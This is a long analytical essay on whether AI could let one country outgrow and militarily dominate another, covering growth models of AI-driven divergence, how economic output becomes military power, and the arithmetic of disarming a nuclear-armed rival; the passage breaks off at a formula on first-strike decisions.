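Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The results show the share of runs in which the gaps eventually close and the share in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Head start | Gaps close: fast capital | Gaps close: slow capital | Hundredfold gap: fast capital | Hundredfold gap: slow capital |
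|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more common but hardly changes how often the gaps close. In the remaining runs the gaps widen very slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income is on average about 1.3 times the follower's, a lead few governments would regard as decisive.

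A hundredfold gap in 20 years is equivalent to a tenfold gain in each of two consecutive decades. About 96 per cent of the runs that reached such a gap involved what Sytsma classes as an intelligence explosion, and they took about ten years on average to reach it. He applies that label whenever λx, which measures the technology gap's self-feedback, is above zero. That is a broad definition, because at 0.01 the gap would take almost 70 years to double through self-feedback alone.

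These shares depend on how Sytsma samples λx, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes 62.5 per cent of draws positive. A positive λx assumes an explosion before the simulation begins, and in this model it always makes the economies diverge. The even draw reflects ignorance about the parameter rather than evidence that an explosion is more likely than not.

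About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have a positive λx, and 1,942 of these (roughly 78 per cent) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 (about 5 per cent) reached a hundredfold gap and more than half converged. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a one-in-ten chance but accepted the rest of the model would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent, rather than the 51 per cent found across all the draws.

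The upper limit for λx is also questionable. Sytsma starts from an estimate that recent progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, or growth of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. He supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast, which adds 4.2 a year. He then assumes that half of that matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying, which leaves about 0.5. But this 0.5 is the speed at which the log gap would widen, whereas the model multiplies λx by the size of the log gap to get that speed. The two agree only when the log gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. At a log gap of 2, the model widens the gap at twice the estimated speed.

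Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income had reached five times its own. The more forceful policy, which he calls full-stack denial, limits the leader's access to advanced computing and slows its expansion of hardware. Its strong form prevented 11.5 per cent of hundredfold gaps when there was an explosion and 92.8 per cent when there was not, though the second figure rests on only about 80 runs. A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented 0.8 per cent and 19.3 per cent respectively.

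The case with plentiful hardware shows the reason for the difference. Strong denial cuts β by 30 per cent and lowers λx by 0.06. In the earlier example with feedbacks of 0.3, that reduces the long-run growth of the log gaps from 10 per cent a year to about 2 per cent. If λx is 0.25 instead of −0.2, the same policy reduces their growth only from about 40 per cent a year to 31 per cent. It is also unclear how a follower would carry out such a policy, since the leader in chips is currently the one restricting exports. The nearest equivalent for a follower is perhaps China's dominance in critical raw materials.

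### Bottlenecks and missing allies

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so adding AI workers has the same effect as adding people. This assumption excludes one of the main reasons economists give for doubting explosive growth, which is that tasks that remain hard to automate limit output. If AI can design a drug in a day but a clinical trial still takes five years, designing drugs even faster will hardly bring them to market sooner.

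An appendix relaxes the assumption. While people still do much of the work, extra AI adds less to output, and every loop that runs through deployment weakens. If human labour halved the strength of the loop in the example above, βρ would fall from 0.09 to 0.045, just above the threshold of 0.04. Sytsma finds that this weakening disappears as AI comes to dominate the workforce, so divergence remains possible.

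That finding depends on AI and people being fairly good substitutes, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The appendix covers values above 1. Below 1, the same formula gives the opposite result, and additional AI becomes less useful as AI becomes more plentiful. Suppose the follower has AI equivalent to nine workers for every human and the leader has 99. With perfect substitution, the leader has ten times as much effective labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, it has only 1.1 times as much, because the same scarce human work limits both countries. The size of the gap may therefore depend more on whether any essential task still requires humans than on who has more AI.

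The model also leaves out third countries and trade in goods and services, so a follower cannot join with others to form a larger market, and the leader cannot lose an ally that supplies its chip-making machines. Davidson treats trading blocs as central because the rest of the world is larger than any one country. Adding blocs to the model would probably help whichever side had more partners, which may not be the follower.

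Sytsma makes two further assumptions that favour very large gaps. The first is that the feedbacks stay equally strong however far apart the economies are. Copying might well become more rewarding as the gap grows, and Sytsma notes that allowing for this would make the gap very large but finite, rather than unlimited. The second is that AI systems reliably do what their owners want.

### AI research and the wider economy in 2026

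The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and examines whether it could cause a second Great Divergence. Historians use that term for the period when the economies of industrialising countries grew far ahead of the rest. The paper compares countries' AI investment, performance and adoption, and reports that many of these measures double every few months.

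The divergence during the Industrial Revolution was much slower than anything Davidson or Sytsma describes. On Maddison's figures, Britain's output rose about 3.3-fold relative to China's between 1820 and 1870, and at that pace a tenfold shift takes almost a century. AI would therefore have to do more than repeat the Industrial Revolution for one economy to outgrow another as quickly as they describe. The administration wants to achieve dominance by exporting American technology, but Davidson argues that exports are one of the main ways a leader loses its lead.

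Whether λx is positive depends largely on whether AI now speeds up AI research, and the companies' own accounts differ. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

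The two statements may be compatible. Kavukcuoglu described AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and that help can matter a great deal while people still set the overall pace. But a company has reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and to play it up in an interview about new products, so neither statement is strong evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own development.

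The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and had unusual access to the AI company Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July.

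The uncertainty is large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is also relevant to Davidson's argument, because it shows a company limiting diffusion without a government telling it to.

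Faster research is also different from automated research. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports early test results for Epoch AI, and his answer is no. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but perform unevenly across it. Experts who met in July 2025 for a workshop behind CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) disagreed about how far automation could go. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)

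Even a doubled pace would not prove that λx is positive. If Chinese laboratories get the same boost seven months later, they stay seven months behind. Those seven months would then cover as much progress as 14 months did before, so the capability gap would widen, as in Davidson's argument. The lead would be self-reinforcing, as it is in Sytsma's explosion runs, only if being further ahead also made the leader pull away faster.

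The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling quickly, which helps the follower to some extent. If software progress halves the computing power needed for a given result every six months, a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present performance in about 14 months, provided its software was equally good. The leader would have improved further by then. How much its lead matters depends on the work, since a company that needs an AI to process invoices gains little from one that can also prove theorems.

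Businesses have so far adopted AI only modestly, which limits how far one country can lead another in deployment. The reinvestment loop is further along, at least in the United States, where spending on AI infrastructure is already 1.4 per cent of GDP. Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to spending between 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP. He uses smartphones as a guide to the speed of deployment. They took about four years to go from 10 to 50 per cent of users. At that pace, a country seven months behind would trail by about six percentage points of adoption.

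## How a larger economy becomes military power

If AI made one economy far larger than another, much of the extra output would be things like software, medicines and data centres rather than weapons. To turn output into armed force, a government has to tax it, order weapons, wait for factories to build them, train people to use them and reorganise its forces around them. Some writing on AI skips these steps. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, asserts at the outset that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". How soon superintelligence could give a military advantage depends on how long each step takes.

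### From taxes to trained forces

Governments can raise defence spending fairly quickly. After North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the United States increased it from about 5 per cent of GDP to about 14 per cent within three years. Expanding production usually takes longer. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American plants were making about 14,000 of the army's standard artillery shells a month. Congress paid for a large expansion, but three years later output was only about 40,000 a month, against an army target of 100,000 by late 2025. One obstacle was that the United States had stopped making TNT in the 1980s.

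Complex weapons take far longer to produce than simple ones such as shells. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in October 2001, and the first aircraft flew in December 2006. The US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in July 2015, almost 14 years after the contract. The Air Force followed in 2016 and the Navy in 2019. The Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until March 2024, when Lockheed had already delivered about 1,000 aircraft.

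Training people also takes time. Basic training lasts only a few months, but Beckley (2010) points out in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* that officers need years of training and that units lose their skills if they stop practising. An army that has just fought can reorganise quickly. German commanders criticised their own performance in Poland in 1939 and made changes before they attacked France the following May. But they already had a capable staff that was used to examining its mistakes, and few armies can build one in a short time.

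### Why spending ratios mislead

Suppose one state has a GDP of 1,000 and its rival has a GDP of 100. The richer state spends 3 per cent on defence, or 30, and the rival spends 20 per cent, or 20. The richer state then has ten times the output but only 1.5 times the defence spending, and the rival could match it by spending 30 per cent. If both spent 20 per cent, the richer state would outspend its rival by ten to one, so the poorer state can keep up only while the richer one spends a much smaller share of its GDP on defence.

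The balance of forces changes more slowly than the balance of spending, because a state fights with equipment it has bought over decades. If two states each have 300 combat aircraft that last 30 years, each must buy ten a year to maintain its fleet. If the richer state starts buying 15 a year while its rival still buys ten, it will have 350 aircraft after ten years, 17 per cent more than its rival. Its fleet will take 30 years to become one and a half times as large as the rival's.

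Comparisons of military spending at market exchange rates understate a poorer state's forces, just as they understate its GDP. The two sides may also need different kinds of forces. Ukraine had hardly any navy after 2022, but it used missiles and sea drones to drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from the Ukrainian coast, at a small fraction of what the fleet had cost.

A large defence budget can also be wasted. In the mid-1930s Italy spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States. According to Beckley, it had too little industry to keep its weapons up to date and entered the Second World War with biplanes that flew at half the speed of Allied aircraft. More detailed counts of troops and weapons have not been much more reliable than budgets as guides to military power. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the best forecast overestimated American losses threefold, and most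 were wrong by more than a factor of ten.

### Economic development and battlefield results

Beckley argues that the missing factor is economic development, which he measures by GDP per head. He thinks a country that produces civilian goods efficiently will also produce better weapons, maintain them better and run its army more competently.

Beckley's main test used a dataset of 381 battles since 1900, which a research organisation had compiled for the US Army. For each battle he measured the loss-exchange ratio, meaning the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. Two other political scientists, Biddle and Long, had already analysed the same battles in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*. They concluded that democracies fight well because they tend to have better-educated people, armies on good terms with their governments, and a Western culture. Beckley repeated their main analysis,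 which covered 223 battles, and added one variable, the attacker's share of the two sides' combined GDP per head. Education and Western culture then ceased to matter, but a recent history of coups was still associated with worse results. Democracy in itself was a handicap in both analyses, and a larger one in Beckley's.

Income has a substantial but not overwhelming effect. Beckley's coefficient for it is −1.89 on the logarithm of the loss-exchange ratio. If that is the natural logarithm, as is usual, an attacker twice as rich per head as the defender would have a ratio about 27 per cent lower than an attacker equally as rich as the defender, and one ten times as rich would have a ratio about 54 per cent lower. Military spending per soldier made no significant difference once the model included income and the other factors, so Beckley concluded that a state cannot simply buy effectiveness.

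That conclusion is tentative. Adding GDP per head raised the share of variation the model explained from 42 to only 46 per cent. When Beckley instead measured development by energy consumption or steel production per head, neither was statistically significant alongside the cultural variables. A few wars, especially the two world wars and the Arab–Israeli wars, also account for much of the data.

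It is also unclear whether the result would hold for a country that AI had made rich. In Beckley's cases, high income usually came with experienced managers, skilled mechanics and competent officials, and he thinks these help make an army effective. Saudi Arabia, which became rich mainly through oil, is many times richer per head than Yemen and has one of the world's largest defence budgets, yet it failed to defeat the Houthi movement there after 2015. Wealth from robots might likewise come without the skills an army needs, although AI might supply some of them.

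In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley (2018) measures a country's net resources by multiplying its GDP by its GDP per head. He compared this measure with the usual indicators in several long rivalries, including Britain's with China, and in data on two centuries of wars and disputes. His measure was better at identifying the winners, but it is still crude. On Maddison's figures, it puts Britain and China about level in 1850, eight years after Britain had easily won the First Opium War.

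The 2018 test also uses the results of wars, which Beckley had argued in 2010 are a poor test of military power because states seldom fight when the outcome is obvious. The side with fewer resources has won about half of modern wars, in his view because the weaker side usually fights only if it cares more about the dispute. This selection should make any material measure look worse than it is, so the success of net resources counts in its favour. But it also means that the data contain few contests between very unequal great powers, the kind a large economic gap would produce.

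### Copying weapons and learning to use them

In Davidson's argument about economic growth, a follower has a good chance of catching up by copying, but weapons may be harder to copy than most civilian products. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli compared two attempts to match a rival's advanced weapon. Britain completed the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had its own version within about three years. China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter took much longer, even though China could use foreign suppliers and cyber espionage. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior, partly because of its engines.

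They attribute the difference to complexity. The F-4 fighter of the late 1950s had about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-22 has about 1.7 million. Because so many parts affect one another, much of the necessary knowledge is in the engineers' experience of solving problems, which a spy cannot steal with the blueprints. Complexity is a persuasive explanation for a long delay, but a less persuasive reason to expect the gap to last. China has since built J-20s in large numbers, moved to its own engines and flown prototypes of a more advanced aircraft.

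A state that can make or buy a weapon may still fail to use it well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must change to use it. Rich states quickly adopt expensive innovations that fit their existing habits. An innovation that requires new career paths, doctrine and ideas about the force's main task can favour a newcomer over an established power. For example, Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies did more to build their tactics around it.

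In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, extends the point from armies to whole economies. He argues that the country that gains most power from a technological revolution is the one that most widely spreads general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are useful in almost every industry. This requires many ordinary engineers rather than a few brilliant inventors. The more familiar account is that a country becomes powerful by inventing something first and dominating a new industry. Ding finds that the United States overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century by spreading new technologies widely, although Germany was ahead in much of the science. In the 1980s Japan led in important electronics industries but did not spread computing through its economy as well as the United States did.

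If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in the best AI models would matter much less than a lead in using them. Segal reports that middle powers such as India, Japan and South Korea are hoping for something similar. But Ding's cases unfolded over decades, and in each one people had to learn the new technology. AI that could install itself in a factory or write its own training manuals would weaken the analogy.

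### Wartime America, the Soviet Union and states that did not arm

American production in the Second World War is the strongest evidence that a large economy can be converted into military power quickly. The United States, whose economy was more than five times the size of Japan's, built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Japan built about 28,000 in 1944. But the United States started with idle factories and about 15 per cent unemployment, and it began rearming well before Pearl Harbor. The navy ordered the aircraft carrier *Essex* in July 1940 and first used it in combat in August 1943. The United States won the Battle of Midway in June 1942 with carriers that had all been in service before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

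The Soviet Union matched the United States in numbers of weapons with a much smaller economy, partly because it appears to have spent a larger share of its output on defence. In the 1980s its economy was perhaps 40 per cent the size of America's. American intelligence estimated that it spent about 15 per cent of its output on defence, which would have equalled 6 per cent of American GDP, or roughly what the United States spent. These estimates were disputed.

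The Soviet military did not match that of the United States in quality. Beckley cites reports that the engines of Soviet T-62 tanks wore out after 500 hours or less, so the army kept its weapons in storage and used them only once or twice a year. In the Gulf War, American tanks could destroy Iraq's Soviet-designed T-72s from 3,700 metres, while some Iraqi shells fired from within 500 metres did no damage. But Iraq had inferior ammunition and poorly trained crews, so the war was not a fair test of the Soviet army. Despite its faults, the Soviet army was strong enough to make NATO doubt for decades that the alliance could win a conventional war in Europe.

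Other states had the wealth but spent little of it on their armed forces. In 1890 the United States had the world's largest economy and an army of fewer than 30,000 men. Japan kept defence spending to about 1 per cent of GDP for decades while its economy was the second largest in the world, because it relied on American protection. Beckley's theory is consistent with this because it concerns what a state could get from a given defence budget, not how large a budget it chooses. Other governments still take such wealth into account because the state may later decide to spend more of it on its military. The United States did, and by 1907 it could send 16 modern battleships around the world.

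### Which delays AI could shorten

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically lead to dominance. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) describes ways either Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops. On this view, a country could build AGI first and still not benefit most from it.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, interviewed senior American defence and scientific officials and identified three ways AI could change relations between states. It could change their ability to use and deter force, the resources that make them powerful, and how well they understand their rivals. All four authors work for OpenAI, which sells AI to the US government and stands to gain if officials come to see computing capacity as a source of national power. The paper is still fairly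 cautious, and leaves open, for example, whether a country with ten times its rival's computing capacity could make discoveries decisively faster.

Research is the step that AI could shorten most directly. Pruet and colleagues consider what would happen if AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, before the last of the 12 Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build went on its first deployment. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and they acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science. They also note that AI has improved fastest on problems with clear right and wrong answers. A new sensor has to work in seawater, and a country would still have to manufacture and deploy thousands of them.

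Robots could shorten production, as in Davidson's account of factories that build more robots and factories. Uncrewed weapons would shorten training, because an air force must train every pilot separately but could copy good flying software into every drone it owns. Such weapons may also be simple enough to make quickly. Ukraine went from making a few thousand drones a year before the invasion to more than a million in 2024, with an economy less than a tenth the size of Russia's at market exchange rates. As this example shows, cheap weapons also make it easier for a poorer state to resist a richer one.

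### Which delays would remain

Testing is difficult to speed up. The F-35's final trials lasted from December 2018 to September 2023, largely because the programme had to wait for a simulator realistic enough to test the aircraft against advanced defences. AI could help to write such a simulator, but engineers would still need measurements of real enemy radars and missiles to check it, and those are hard to obtain.

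Armed forces may also be slow to accept what works. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects people to misjudge a new technology, perhaps relying on it too much at first and too little later, when it has improved. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AGI could produce strategic surprise only if armed forces had integrated it into their capabilities. Defeat might speed up adoption, as it often has before, and so might fear of a rival that had already adopted the technology.

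Pruet and colleagues propose measuring part of the problem as compute mobilization latency, the time between a government's decision to use a country's computing capacity for a national purpose and the moment that capacity is available. A country with many private data centres might have much more computing capacity than a rival and still be slower to use it in a crisis, if the rival's data centres already served its armed forces.

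Delays like these reduce a leader's advantage more the faster its economy grows. In the example of two states with 300 aircraft each, the richer one's orders might double every year, in line with its output, from ten to 20, 40, 80 and so on. If its factories delivered each order within the year, it would have about 69 times as many aircraft as its rival after ten years. If each order took five years to arrive, the two fleets would still be equal after five years, and after ten the richer state would have 2.9 times as many. A government that expected its rival to outbuild it would therefore have several years in which its own forces still matched the leader's. If it also had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack, even a lead of 69 to 1 in aircraft might not make it give way.

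## Whether a richer state could overcome a nuclear-armed rival

A state with 69 times as many aircraft as its rival could probably destroy the rival's air force and army. But it could not safely march on the rival's capital if the rival could destroy several of the richer state's cities in response. To overcome such a rival, the richer state would have to disarm it, or get what it wants through pressure that never provokes a nuclear response.

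### What a decisive strategic advantage requires

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that how great they must be depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination also takes more than the ability to destroy a rival, since Russia and the United States can each destroy the other but neither dominates.

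Later writers have tied the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to nuclear weapons. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says a state has this advantage if it can disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which leaves the nuclear balance in place, from a "strategic monopoly" that overturns it. Economic dominance does not necessarily bring either. A state with what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage could be a hundred times as rich as its rival and still be unable to disarm it.

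Pimpale's definition is easier to test than Bostrom's, but it leaves out what happens after the strike. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed this gap in a March 2026 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy noted that the United States lost its wars in Vietnam and against the Taliban despite clear technological dominance in both.

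The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not use them to rule the world, and it may not have been able to. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's discussion of a chapter by Bostrom, one reader suggested that an early atomic attack on Soviet cities could have brought world domination. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, because it had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

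The size of the lead a state needs also depends on how much damage it would accept. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argued that AI could make a country much less sensitive to retaliation, because the country could spread its AI systems widely and replace any it lost with copies. The essay's author agreed that a government willing to absorb more damage needs a smaller lead, and worried that automation would remove a practical reason for governments to protect their citizens.

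### The case for a disarming strike

The argument that AI could let a leader disarm a nuclear power has five premises:

1. The leader can find nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons.
2. It can destroy or disable them almost at once.
3. It can stop the weapons that survive.
4. It trusts its own estimate of success enough to act.
5. It can do all this before the rival adapts.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading state could then afford to watch the places where a rival hides its weapons, build more accurate missiles and deploy a large missile defence, all at once.

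Whether a richer state could overcome a nuclear-armed rival depends largely on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by the other. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI reduced the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 and the rival had no such AI, the richer state could add interceptors more cheaply than the rival could add missiles.

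A tenfold saving is more than Pimpale's evidence supports. Two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, only production costs would remain, at 31 to 51 per cent of the total, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require AI to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects some of this reduction, because the price of a bought component includes its maker's research costs. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Better robots, which are not included in the forecast, could reduce costs further.

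Leopold Aschenbrenner's version of the argument assumes much more capable AI. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib report his claim that superintelligent systems could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think he could be right, but that this is far from obvious.

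Some scholars thought deterrence was eroding well before recent advances in AI. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and found that it had a good chance of destroying every Russian long-range nuclear weapon. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that they were still defending the claim 17 years later. Pimpale draws on their work but acknowledges that the 2006 model made several optimistic assumptions. An official American study in 1983 also used generous assumptions to find that the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. So the United States has come close to a disarming capability before, at least on paper, and did not use it.

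### Present arsenals and the arithmetic of a perfect strike

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes yearly estimates of nuclear arsenals. Its estimates for January 2025, which exclude retired warheads, are below.

| State | Warheads |
|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 |
| United States | 3,700 |
| China | 600 |
| France | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 225 |
| India | 180 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
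| Israel | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 |

SIPRI thought China was adding about 100 warheads a year, so its total is probably higher now. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) describes China as surging towards parity with the United States, but on these figures it had only about a sixth as many warheads. *Defense Dossier* (2026) says Russia and China together have a large advantage in numbers, and their combined total in the table is about a third larger than America's.

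An attacker has to destroy launchers rather than individual warheads. A submarine is a single target, but Winter-Levy says one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Britain keeps its whole arsenal of 225 warheads on four submarines, so it presents far fewer targets than warheads.

Suppose a rival has 200 targets and the leader has the same chance *p* of destroying each one, independently of the others. An average of 200 × (1 − *p*) targets survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*²⁰⁰.

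| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | less than 1 in a billion |
| 95% | 10 | about 1 in 29,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 90% |

A leading state willing to accept some retaliation could settle for a less reliable first strike. With a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target, it would have about a 98 per cent chance of leaving no more than five launchers. Whether that counts as success depends on the damage those launchers could do. If one were a submarine, they might carry 200 warheads between them.

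Failures in a real attack would be correlated, because the same satellites, software and intelligence would guide every part of it. Suppose the leader has a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each target if its plan works as intended. But there is a 5 per cent chance that something goes wrong with the whole plan, such as a leak or an undetected deception, in which case the chance of destroying each target drops to 50 per cent. The leader then has about an 86 per cent chance of destroying every target and a 5 per cent chance of leaving around 100 targets intact.

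Averaged over both possibilities, the leader's chance of destroying any one target is about 97.5 per cent. If failures at that rate were independent, the chance of destroying every target would be only about 0.6 per cent, but the chance of 100 targets surviving would be practically zero. Correlated failure therefore makes both a perfect strike and a disastrous one more likely. More accurate missiles would not reduce the 5 per cent risk, and the leader would have no good way to measure it.

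### Finding and destroying the weapons

Missile silos do not move, so an attacker usually knows where they are. Submarines and the mobile launchers that Russia and China carry on trucks are much harder to find. AI could help, because governments probably already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy called the search for mobile launchers a classic pattern-recognition problem and thought AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search.

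The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, according to research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green that Winter-Levy cites. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the United States could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal.

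James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that AI would not solve the problem either. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he accepts that AI might become extraordinarily good at combining data from different sensors. But the attacker would still depend on an enormous amount of equipment working as intended. The rival could also make the search harder with decoys and random movements, which no amount of intelligence could predict if the rival made the random choices in private.

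According to Fearon, Edward Geist of RAND goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), claiming that the sensor problem in a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that no possible computer could solve it in a useful time. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Problems that are intractable in general often have good approximate solutions in practice, and an attacker might not need a perfect answer. But an approximate answer is much less useful when a single missed submarine could destroy dozens of cities.

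Decoys also use up the attacker's weapons. If the rival hid its 200 real targets among 800 convincing decoys, the leader would have to attack all 1,000. At two warheads each, that would take 2,000 warheads, more than the approximately 1,770 that SIPRI estimated the United States had deployed in January 2025. The rival would not need advanced AI to build decoys or cover roads with netting, but it would have to be confident that the leader's AI could not find the real targets anyway.

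Even if the leader found all of its rival's nuclear weapons, it would have to strike before the rival could respond. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons might attack command systems and nuclear weapons quickly enough to endanger a second strike. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten a rival's command system, although he thinks they might only delay the rival's response.

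Breaking the chain of command might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible even if its leaders were dead. Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are fairly simple and not networked, so an enemy could not hack them directly, though it might hack the systems that carry launch orders.

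### Stopping the weapons that survive

A missile defence would let the leader succeed with an imperfect strike. If the strike had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the 200 targets and every survivor launched one warhead, a defence that stopped about 95 per cent of warheads would give a 90 per cent chance that no warheads got through.

Present defences are far from that standard. Pimpale says the United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If a rival could still launch ten warheads after a strike, the United States could fire four interceptors at each warhead and have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping it. Even if the rival used no decoys and the interceptors failed independently, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one warhead got through.

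A richer state could buy many more interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, or $175 billion a year, for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. That is about half a per cent of American GDP. If AI made the American economy ten times as large, the same system would cost about a twentieth of a per cent. Growth might therefore make a defence against a small arsenal cheap relative to GDP.

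Large arsenals are harder to defend against because the rival can launch many missiles together from one area. Interceptors in orbit keep moving, so the leader has to buy enough to keep some within reach of every launch site at all times. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At the $100,000 each in Pimpale's example, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million, against $1 million for the missile. Even at a hundredth of that price, the 1,600 interceptors would cost more than the missile.

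Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, supported by thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground. If stopping each missile requires 1,600 interceptors in orbit, the orbital system could stop about 60 missiles launched together from the same area. That might be enough after a very successful first strike, but not against an undamaged Russian arsenal. A rival could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon points to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has developed partly, it seems, out of concern about American missile defence. He thinks a nearly perfect shield would push rivals to find other methods.

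### Whether a leader would trust the plan

A government that could probably disarm its rival would still have to decide whether to try. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for the value *V* that winning must have before a first strike is worthwhile:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

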